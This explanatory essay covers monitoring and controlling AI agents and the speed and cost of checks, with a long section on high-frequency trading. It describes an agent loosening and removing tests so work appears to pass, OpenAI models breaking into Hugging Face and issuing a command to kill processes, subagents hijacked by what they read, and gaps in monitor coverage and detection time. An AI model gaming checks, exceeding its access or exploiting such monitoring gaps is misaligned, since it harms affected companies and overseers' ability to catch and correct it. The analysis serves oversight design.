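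The exemption for edits is less safe in some projects than in others. Version control can restore only committed work, so an agent could permanently overwrite an afternoon's uncommitted changes. Some projects contain files that another program runs automatically when they change. An edit to one of these files can take effect without any command for the classifier to examine, so a developer might want to check such edits inline.

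The classifier checks each subagent's work twice. The first check runs before the main agent hands over a task, and it can block the handoff. It has to run then because the subagent would treat the main agent's instruction as if it came from the user. The second check runs when the subagent finishes, and it reviews everything the subagent did in case something the subagent read had hijacked it. A flag at this stage only adds a warning to the results. The subagent's actions have already run, so the warning mainly protects what the main agent does next.

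When the classifier blocks an action, the session continues. The agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way and not to work around the block. After three denials in a row, or 20 in total, Claude Code stops the model and asks the user. If it is running in a mode where it can't ask, it ends the process.

This means false alarms cause little disruption. At auto mode's false positive rate of 0.4%, a harmless session would reach 20 denials after about 5,000 classified actions on average. Three false alarms in a row would almost never happen if the errors were independent, but they probably cluster somewhat, because an agent that has just been refused is likely to try something similar.

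The rule offers less protection against an agent that keeps attempting something dangerous. In Anthropic's small sample of real cases, the classifier missed 17% of dangerous actions. If each attempt had that chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of three would succeed before the rule took effect would be 1 − 0.83³ = 43%. That risk may be lower in practice, since a classifier that blocks one attempt will probably block a similar one. Even so, if an action would destroy a company's records, bringing in a person after the first denial would be reasonable.

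### When only the whole session reveals the harm

Suppose a user asks an agent to make a program pass its tests. Overnight, the agent makes forty edits to the tests, loosening one because it seems outdated and removing another because it is slow. Each edit has a plausible reason, but by morning the tests no longer check anything. A monitor that judged each edit separately could approve them all and miss the problem.

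OpenAI reached a similar conclusion about models that work for hours or days. It found that checks on individual actions no longer showed where the whole sequence was leading, and added a monitor that follows the session as it develops.

An inline check could in principle reread the entire session before each step, but the reading soon gets out of hand. If each of 1,000 steps adds 2,000 tokens, the finished record is two million tokens long. A monitor that reread everything each time would process 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 1,000) tokens, or about a billion, which is 500 times the length of the session. Less frequent reviews need far less reading but allow the harm to continue for longer:

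| When the monitor reads the session so far | Tokens read | Steps the agent can take before the next review |
|---|---|---|
| Before every step | 1 billion | None |
| After every 50 steps | 21 million | Up to 50 |
| Once, at the end | 2 million | Up to 1,000 |

Reusing earlier computation reduces the work of rereading, but it doesn't help with the early steps, because the evidence that would make them look suspicious doesn't exist yet.

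A thorough review of long sessions can also be expensive. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes an investigation by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. METR used AI to analyze about 1,300 agent transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and 1.2 million fragments of files. The analysis cost roughly $400,000, or about $300 per transcript. METR was reconstructing a complicated incident, so a routine review should cost much less, but a similar review still couldn't be run before each command.

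A review of the whole session can still block the session's result if that result can wait. In the testing example, the developer could let the agent edit freely all night and hold back the merge, the step that adds its changes to the shared project, until the monitor has checked the full record. A ten-minute review would delay the merge by ten minutes without slowing any of the 1,000 steps. Any emails the agent sends during the night need a separate check, because holding back the merge won't recall them.

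### OpenAI's monitoring up to the Hugging Face incident

In March 2026, OpenAI reviewed its internal coding agents' sessions within 30 minutes of completion. The monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of OpenAI's most powerful models at the time. It covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic and had access to the agents' reasoning as well as their actions. A ten-minute session would be reviewed within 40 minutes of its start. But if an agent did something harmful one hour into a 30-hour session, the review could come as late as 29.5 hours after the harmful action.

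The long-running model that entered the training contest also misbehaved in other ways, and OpenAI suspended internal access to it. Before restoring limited access, OpenAI added the monitor that follows whole sessions. This monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm is false. The verdict therefore no longer has to wait until the session ends.

OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. This evidence is weak because OpenAI gave no catch rate and a replayed model doesn't always repeat its mistakes. One missed action was a command to kill every process the model had permission to kill on its machine. It did no damage because it timed out before running, so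 its low severity was partly luck. An inline check would have had to judge the command without knowing the outcome.

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during an internal OpenAI test of their hacking ability. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company's monitoring had focused on internal use of its most advanced models and on their reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and reward. The monitoring did not cover every run in which models used tools. The test also ran without the safeguards of OpenAI's public products, because it was meant to measure what the models could do.

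According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents gained internet access on July 8 and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and 13. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on July 19 and linked it to Hugging Face the next day. Detection came 11 days after the agents gained internet access and eight days after the compromise began. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recounts that the alert came from a security system that flagged unusual use of credentials. Hugging Face had announced the break-in three days before that alert.

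OpenAI had received an earlier alert on June 27, when a security tool flagged unusual network activity. Responders traced the activity to a run of the same test, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it.

OpenAI says, in a passage quoted in *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), that its current reasoning monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. If so, an asynchronous check would have been fast enough, even if staff had taken an hour to respond. Henry points out that, on this account, the problem was that the monitor wasn't running. The estimate benefits from hindsight, because OpenAI improved the monitor's ability to recognize this kind of behavior while studying the incident. The page would also have helped only if staff had acted on it, which they had not done in June.

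### From alerts to automatic stops

By August 18, OpenAI had extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, a stronger model then in development, it monitored every use of the model with tools. The system is a cascade in which activation probes check every token the model produces and escalate possible problems to automated investigators, which use more computation at each stage. The investigators examine the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events.

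OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting something concerning. If the agent has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Under this rule, an ambiguous alert like the one in June should now stop the run. But up to an hour can still pass between detection and the pause, during which an agent that takes a step every ten seconds would take 360 steps.

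OpenAI put the compute overhead at roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored (the computation a model uses to produce output), though this varies widely between workloads. That is far higher than the roughly 1% for Anthropic's cascade against jailbreaks, but OpenAI's investigators have to work out what an agent has been doing over a long session.

In September, OpenAI released Astra to the public with a similar system that doesn't wait for staff. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), classifiers check the model's reasoning and actions and automatically stop activity that may be unauthorized. Users of ChatGPT or Codex may then be asked to review the action before the work continues. For customers who reach the model through their own software, the task stops. Auto mode makes the same distinction, presumably because both systems may run with nobody there to ask.

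The monitor covers all outside use of Astra with tools, which OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says has a "significant compute cost". Neither post gives a false positive rate or the time from a harmful act to the stop, so outsiders can't calculate how much harm might get through or how many legitimate tasks the monitor would stop. OpenAI warns customers to expect some mistaken interruptions, including in long-running tasks and in work that seems unrelated to computer security.

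OpenAI described its internal system again on October 29 in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). The system has four automated layers, followed by a human response. Activation probes run first, then a model reviews what they flag, an agent investigates, and a further automated investigation follows. OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits its current internal traffic and has people try to defeat the monitors.

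All these checks depend on being able to stop an agent once somebody has decided to. In November, OpenAI's *Control Room* described a central system that covers every research workload that runs a model and can halt the model's output within 35 seconds of that decision. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how it works. The monitor sends the job's identifier to Control Room, and when the job next asks for model output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission. Stopping a job can take up to 35 seconds because that software keeps temporary copies of earlier permissions, and OpenAI is working to shorten the delay. If Control Room fails, the software refuses all requests from the jobs it covers.

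Depending on the risk, the monitor can raise an alert or pause a job directly. A direct pause avoids the half hour allowed for staff to investigate. For the agent that costs $50 a second, the 35 seconds would then add at most $1,750 to the loss. Stopping the model's output may not end a program the agent has already started, so responders may have to shut that down separately.

### Example: an agent that makes purchases

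Suppose a company's agent places 1,000 orders in an eight-hour day. All figures for the company and its checks are assumptions. Of these orders, 950 are for ordinary goods at $100 each. The company can cancel these free of charge within an hour, and after that a return costs 30% of the price. The other 50 are for gift cards and non-refundable tickets at $400 each, which are final as soon as the agent buys them.

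One order in 200 is wrong, and a wrong order that nobody reverses is a total loss. On an average day, the agent therefore spends $475 on wrong ordinary goods and $100 on wrong final purchases.

The company can run a check at one of three points. An inline check takes two seconds per order and catches 80% of the wrong ones. An asynchronous check finishes one minute after the order and catches 95%, because it has time to read more of the session. It automatically cancels the wrong orders it catches if it can. An overnight audit catches 99%, but by then orders can no longer be cancelled for free.

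| Placement | Daily loss on ordinary goods | Daily loss on final purchases | Total | Delay per order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inline check | $95 | $20 | $115 | 2 seconds |
| Asynchronous check | $24 | $100 | $124 | None |
| Overnight audit | $146 | $100 | $246 | None |

The audit finds nearly all the wrong orders but still leads to the largest loss, because the company has to pay for returns. Judging by the totals, the inline check is slightly better than the asynchronous one. But if the company checks final purchases inline and ordinary goods afterwards, the loss falls to $24 + $20 = $44 a day. The combined delay also falls, from 2,000 seconds (33 minutes) to 100 seconds, since only 50 orders have to wait.

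Delayed release would reduce losses further if the gift cards and tickets can wait a minute. The company could hold them until the slower, more accurate check has finished. This would cut the loss on them from $20 to $5 and the total to about $29. The agent could carry on with other orders in the meantime.

These results depend on the slower check being more accurate and on the sellers cancelling promptly. If the asynchronous check also caught only 80%, losses on ordinary goods would be the same with either check, and the only reason to check afterwards would be to save time. If the asynchronous check caught 95% but the sellers cancelled fewer than about 84% of the orders it flagged, the inline check would prevent more of the loss.

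Faster hardware could make the delay almost irrelevant. *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token* (Manohararajah and Thangarasa, 2026) reports that a small model's average reasoning turn took 2.46 seconds on a B300, a current NVIDIA chip, and would take an estimated 57 milliseconds on a chip that its authors have designed but not yet built. If a check on each order took 57 milliseconds, checking 1,000 orders a day would add less than a minute in total. The company might then check every order inline and use the asynchronous check to catch wrong orders that the inline check missed.

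False alarms could take more time than the checks. Suppose each check wrongly flags 1% of sound orders, about ten a day, and an employee needs ten minutes to clear each one. If a flag holds or cancels only that order, the agent can keep working. If every flag stops the agent, it loses 100 minutes of its eight-hour day. The company could instead stop the agent after three flags in a row, as auto mode does. If the errors are independent, false alarms alone would stop the agent about once in 1,000 days.

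The company also has to plan for an agent that gets stuck in a loop. If an agent orders the same $100 item every five seconds and the asynchronous check flags each copy, the third flag arrives after 70 seconds. By then the agent has placed 15 orders, and the company can still cancel all of them. With only the overnight audit, the loop could run for the whole day and produce 5,760 orders worth $576,000, which would cost about $173,000 to return. The inline check might not help either, because if it approves the first copy, it may well approve the rest.

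A fixed spending limit would guard against this without a model. The agent normally spends about $2,400 in ten minutes, so the company could refuse any order that would take the ten-minute total above $5,000. The limit would stop the loop after 50 orders, a little over four minutes after it began, and the company could cancel them all. If the agent were buying $400 gift cards, the same limit would let through 12, worth $4,800, so purchases that can't be cancelled need a lower limit.

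## Competition over speed and who bears the cost of checking

A company whose agent buys office supplies can accept a two-second check, because no rival is trying to place the same order first. A trading firm that adds even a few microseconds of checking when its rivals don't may lose business to them.

### Why firms skip checks they would accept as a common rule

Suppose two equally fast firms compete for trades worth $100 a day and each wins half. A check would save a firm $10 a day in mistaken orders, but it would also make the firm lose every race against a rival that doesn't check. Each firm's daily result depends on what both do:

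| | Rival checks | Rival doesn't check |
|---|---|---|
| Firm checks | $50 | $0 |
| Firm doesn't check | $90 | $40 |

Each firm earns $40 more by skipping the check, whatever its rival does. Both therefore skip it and earn $40 each, although they would earn $50 each if both checked. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A rule that makes both firms check, as Rule 15c3-5 did for US brokers, slows them equally and so doesn't change which one is faster.

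Suppose skipping a check is worth $50 a day to a firm. If the resulting mistakes cost the firm more than that, it would run the check even without a rule. But a firm counts only the losses it has to bear. If the mistakes cost it $10 a day and cost other people $60, it still has a reason to skip the check.

A common rule solves this problem only if it covers every competitor, since a firm outside the rule could win all the races. Regulators also have to enforce it. In this example, skipping the check is worth $40 a day, or about $10,000 a year. If the firm has a one in ten chance of being caught each year, the fine has to exceed $100,000 to outweigh the gain.

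The required check must also be able to stop something. Merrill Lynch's oversized limits took as long to apply as sensible ones, but a firm that can comply with a rule using such limits can also comply using a simpler, faster check that catches nothing. If some firms can run the same check faster than others, they will compete on that speed instead. US brokers were advertising the speed of their checks as soon as the SEC adopted its rule.

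### What the trading race is worth

Suppose a firm offers shares at £10.00 and public news raises their value to £10.05. The firm tries to cancel its outdated offer while others try to buy at the old price, and the exchange processes their messages one at a time. Economists call buying at the outdated price latency arbitrage, or sniping. If five equally fast firms compete, including the one that made the offer, there is an 80% chance that one of the other four buys the shares before the offer is cancelled.

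*Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”* (Aquilina, Budish and O’Neill, 2021) uses message records from the London Stock Exchange that include failed attempts to buy, sell or cancel. Ordinary market data omit these attempts, so they show only who won a race between traders. The records cover about 2.2 billion messages over 43 trading days in 2015, for the 350 largest UK-listed companies. A clock at the outer edge of the exchange's network timed each message, so the researchers could compare arrivals to the microsecond.

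The study counted a race when at least two participants tried to trade against or cancel offers in the same stock at the same price, and at least one succeeded and one failed. The messages also had to arrive too close together for the second sender to have reacted to the first, within a window that averaged about 200 microseconds.

A typical stock among the 100 largest had 537 races a day, about one a minute. These races lasted a total of 0.043 seconds a day but accounted for about a fifth of trading. The most common winning margin was 5 to 10 microseconds, and the median was 46 microseconds. A firm that added a 10-microsecond check, the speed Lime Brokerage advertised in 2010, would therefore lose some of the races it would otherwise win, but far from all of them. The exchange's own entry points, which perform risk checks among other things, vary slightly in speed, so in about 4% of races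 the winning message had arrived after the losing one.

The average race was worth only about £2. Added up, the races cost 0.42 hundredths of a percent of everything traded, or 42 pence per £10,000. The total depends heavily on how close together two messages must be to count as a race:

| Longest gap between messages | Share of trading in races | Cost per £10,000 traded | Estimate for world stock markets, 2018 |
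|---|---|---|---|
| 50 microseconds | 10% | 20p | $2.3 billion |
| About 200 microseconds (main estimate) | 21% | 42p | $4.8 billion |
| 3 milliseconds | 44% | 74p | $8.4 billion |

Investors ultimately pay for this, according to the model in Budish (2023), *The Case for Frequent Batch Auctions*. Firms that offer to trade at any moment buy slightly below a share's value and sell slightly above it. The gap between the two prices, the spread, has to bring in enough to cover what they lose to snipers:

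*investor orders per hour × half the spread = price jumps per hour larger than half the spread × average gain from sniping one*

For example, suppose investors trade 100 shares an hour, one at a time, and the price jumps by 5.5 cents ten times an hour. The two sides balance when half the spread is 0.5 cents, because both then equal 50 cents an hour: 100 × 0.5 and 10 × (5.5 − 0.5). More firms join the race until together they spend that 50 cents an hour on speed. One company spent $300 million on a cable that cut the round-trip time for data between New York and Chicago from 16 to 13 milliseconds, and faster links soon made it obsolete.

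The London data also show how tempted a firm might be to skip a check. The most successful firm won 21% of races. If those races were of average value, it made about £28,000 a day from them, or £7 million a year. Knight Capital's error cost about £300 million at the exchange rate of the time, more than 40 years of such profits. A check that made this firm lose every race in London would still be worth having if it reduced the yearly chance of a Knight-sized error by more than about 2.3 percentage points. The real threshold is higher because such firms race on many exchanges.

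### Objections to the estimate

Trading firms think these figures are much too high. In *FCA Occasional Paper “Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading ‘Arms Race’”* (2020), FIA EPTA, an association of 28 European trading firms, criticised an earlier version of the study. It pointed out that nobody tried to cancel the offer in about 70% of the races, which might mean the firm that made it was content to trade.

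The data give some reason to doubt this. Firms whose offers were taken in a race lost money on average, but they made a little on other trades. Many may have been too slow to cancel within the window. When Aquilina and colleagues extended the window to three milliseconds and counted only races with an attempted cancellation, the cost was still about 85% of the main estimate. But a longer window also picks up more unrelated messages.

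FIA EPTA also considers 200 microseconds too long, because fast firms can react in 29 to 50, and a second firm may have seen newer information by then. It reduced the UK total from £60 million a year to £3.1 million by applying a 50-microsecond limit, requiring a cancellation, and making a deduction for closing auctions, where sniping can't occur. The deduction seems to be a mistake, at least for the 2021 version of the study, whose UK total is already based on trading in regular hours. Requiring a cancellation within 50 microseconds also leaves out slower firms, which are the most likely victims.

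The worldwide figure is harder to defend because it extrapolates from London, which handled only about 2.6% of world share trading on electronic order books. Aquilina and colleagues acknowledge that their extrapolation ignores differences between markets, and London has changed how it distributes trading data since 2015. On the other hand, the figure leaves out futures, bonds and currencies, where similar races occur.

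Narrower definitions give far smaller sums. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *A Response to Dolgopolov’s Critique of “How Rigged Are Stock Markets?”* (2017) puts one kind of latency arbitrage at about $3 million a year across the US market. The estimate covers only off-exchange trades at outdated prices from a slower public data feed. A high-frequency trader quoted in Marginal Revolution's *From the comments, on high frequency trading* (2013) estimated that the industry spent about $1 billion on speed and considered that small for a market of this size.

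### Batch auctions

Exchanges could also reduce the value of speed. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, propose that exchanges collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then match them at a single price. Within an interval, it no longer matters which order came first. If several firms want the same outdated offer, they have to outbid each other, and the firm that made the offer usually has time to cancel it.

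A simple formula in *Libra* (2019), a paper on the design of exchanges, gives the speed advantage that remains. If one firm is slower than another by a time *d* and the interval lasts *L*, news that breaks at a random moment reaches both in time for the same auction with this probability:

*(L − d) ÷ L*

If auctions ran every tenth of a second, a firm slowed by a 10-microsecond check would land in a later auction than its rival once in 10,000 times. With a one-millisecond check, this would happen once in 100 times. A firm could therefore spend a hundred times as long checking its orders as Lime's software did and lose very little, even if its rivals did not.

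According to *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), prices go out of date during long intervals between batch auctions, while short intervals leave some room for sniping. The trader quoted by Marginal Revolution thought batch auctions would be far worse than the problem they were supposed to solve.

The evidence on how well auctions work is mixed. *Optimal Rebate Design* (2025) describes a study by Jusselin and colleagues that used data from Euronext, a European exchange group, and concluded that auctions often work better than continuous trading. But *Clearing time randomization and transaction fees for auction market design* (2024) cites a study in which Zhang and Ibikunle found that auctions lasting less than a second reduced losses to better-informed traders but widened spreads and made prices reflect information less efficiently. The wider spreads contradict a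 central prediction of the theory. However, European auctions of this kind run beside continuous markets, where traders can still race, so they don't test what would happen if auctions replaced continuous trading.

No major exchange has made that change, according to *Minimalist Market Design* (2024). One reason may be that exchanges make money from the race. In the model in *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation* (Budish, Lee and Shim, 2024), competition keeps trading fees low, but exchanges profit from selling fast connections and data. An exchange that made speed worthless would lose that income, so the existing design can survive even if investors would be better off without it.

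### Deliberate delays

IEX, a US stock exchange, delays every incoming order by 350 microseconds. During the delay, IEX can update its record of prices on other exchanges, which protects some waiting orders from trades at outdated prices. The delay doesn't change the sequence in which orders arrive, because it applies equally to all traders.

IEX needed the SEC's permission to operate as an exchange. The SEC's trade-through rule generally bars exchanges from trading at a worse price than another exchange is displaying, but it protects only prices that are immediately available. In June 2016 the SEC approved IEX and decided that a price could still count as immediate after a very small delay. According to the law firm Katten's summary, *SEC approves IEX as a national securities exchange*, SEC staff considered delays of up to a millisecond acceptable because distance and equipment already caused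 delays of that size.

An exchange can also delay only the orders that might snipe an offer, which gives the firm that made the offer a head start. The 2020 version of *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation* presents such asymmetric delays as an alternative to batch auctions. They are more controversial because they favor one side of the trade. In 2020 the SEC rejected a proposal by another exchange, Cboe EDGA, for a four-millisecond delay of this kind.

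*How Much Screening Buys a Second?* (2026) cites a model by Brolley and Cimon in which a delay on one exchange leads better-informed traders to concentrate on the faster one. Spreads might then narrow on the slow exchange and widen on the fast one, so comparing the two would overstate the delay's benefit to the whole market.

The SEC has since allowed a similar arrangement for options. In September 2025 it approved IEX Options, which combines a short delay with an optional tool that protects market makers, the firms that continuously offer to buy and sell, from trades at outdated prices. In October 2026 OCC, the clearing house for US options, announced that it would serve the new exchange. Law360's *SEC Proposes Rescinding Trade-Through Rule* reports a June 2026 proposal to end other exchanges' duty to respect IEX's prices. If the rule is rescinded, IEX would have to attract orders without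 that legal support.

For risk checks, a uniform 350-microsecond delay helps less than a batch auction. The delay starts only when an order reaches the exchange, so a firm that checks its orders before sending them still arrives later than one that doesn't. But the exchange could run its own checks during the delay without slowing anyone further. It would have time for 35 consecutive checks of 10 microseconds each.

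### Whether AI providers face the same pressure

AI providers are under less pressure to save time than trading firms are. Only one trading firm can take a given offer, whereas a coding agent that takes a second longer than a rival can still finish its user's task. A provider that adds a check loses business only if customers notice the delay and mind it enough to switch. However, checks can also cost money, interrupt people and block harmless requests, and users can often turn them off without changing providers.

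In data Anthropic published in August 2026, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks off, and users approved 97% of the prompts they saw. The share of users with a standing rule that lets some shell commands run without asking was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Some of the sessions without checks may have run in a sandbox, where turning them off is reasonable. But Gusto, a payroll software company, adopted auto mode because constant prompts were leading its engineers to bypass permissions altogether.

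A check that interrupts less can help a provider compete. Among business customers who adopted auto mode, users completed about 25% more pull requests (sets of proposed code changes) than others. More productive teams may have been quicker to adopt it, so the classifier may not account for the whole difference. The comparison is also mainly with asking a person for approval, and it doesn't measure how much work is lost by using auto mode instead of no check at all. At Gusto, about one session in ten included a refusal by the classifier.

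There is much less evidence about delay alone. The waits in Tan and colleagues' experiment had no significant effect on use, but we can't tell from that result, or from the data on why users interrupt Claude Code, how many customers a provider would lose by adding a one-second check. A provider could find out by giving randomly chosen users a slightly slower check and counting how many turn it off or cancel their subscriptions.

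The cost of computation is easier to shift. Auto mode's classifier uses extra tokens for each tool call it examines, and customers paid for those tokens until August 2026, when Anthropic stopped charging for them on its individual and team plans. It planned to do the same for large companies and for developers who use its models through their own software. Customers who aren't charged for the tokens no longer save money by turning the classifier off, but Anthropic pays for them instead, which gives it a reason to keep the classifier cheap.

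The strength of that reason depends on the overhead. Suppose a provider spends $80 on computation for every $100 of revenue. A monitor with 1% overhead, like Anthropic's classifiers against jailbreaks, would cost it 80 cents. One with 20% overhead, like OpenAI's internal monitoring, would cost $16 of the remaining $20. The provider would then have to raise prices, accept a much lower profit or check less. If its rivals had to run an equally expensive monitor, it could raise prices with less risk of losing customers.

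OpenAI has nevertheless accepted some delay and disruption without a common rule. Before releasing Astra, it warned customers that extra safety checks could slow, pause or stop legitimate work, and said it expected more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted. It had also delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks to strengthen its safeguards. OpenAI had just had a serious incident, so this doesn't show that it or other providers would do the same in ordinary times. OpenAI also plans to adjust the safeguards to interrupt users less, which could mean improving the checks or loosening them.

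Providers can compete on safety too, if customers can see the difference. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside company, to test coding agents against prompt injection. None of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.8% succeeded with Codex's automatic review on and 19% with full access, so the review stopped roughly 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Claude's own check made much less difference, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded without it, so most of Claude's advantage in this test came from the models. Anthropic chose to publish the comparison, and OpenAI had updated its review shortly before, so a customer would want a more recent test by someone with no stake in the result.

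### What AI laws require

The main AI laws in Europe and the United States require some monitoring but let companies decide how fast it must be. The European Union's AI Act sets its most detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or critical infrastructure. Providers must build these systems to record events automatically and to let a person oversee and stop them. Organizations that use them must monitor them and suspend their use if they present a serious risk. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them. An ordinary coding agent like the one that deleted PocketOS's data would usually fall outside the high-risk category anyway.

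One provision of the Act amounts to an inline check. If a high-risk system identifies someone remotely, for example by their face, the organization using it may not act on the match until two qualified people have separately confirmed it. Some police and border work is exempt. The Act sets no time limit for this check.

The Act separately requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents without undue delay, but it doesn't require them to check each output or action before release.

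California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of advanced models to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, and how it manages the risk that a model used internally gets around oversight. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also requires a published framework. Neither law prescribes a particular monitor or specifies which checks must block.

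All three laws set deadlines for reporting, but none sets one for detection:

| Law | Deadline for reporting an incident | Deadline for detecting it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (high-risk systems) | 15 days after becoming aware of it, 10 days if someone died, 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | None |
| SB 53 | 15 days after discovery, 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | None |
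| RAISE Act | 72 hours once the developer knows of it | None |

California and New York count their deadlines for reporting AI incidents from when the developer notices the incident. If an agent broke into another company's systems, its developer might notice eight days later, about as long as OpenAI took in the Hugging Face incident. Provided the break-in counted as a reportable incident without imminent danger to life, a report on day 23 would meet California's deadline, and one on day 11 would meet New York's. A developer that took six months to notice could still report on time. By contrast, Europe's rules for algorithmic trading require real-time alerts within five seconds of the event itself.

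A reporting deadline can make monitoring less attractive. The deadline runs from when the developer learns of an incident, so a developer that looks less carefully will have less to report. SB 53 limits this somewhat by requiring developers to follow their own frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. But each developer writes its own framework, so a careful company may commit to expensive checks while a rival promises much less. The requirement also applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so smaller competitors can offer agents without a framework.
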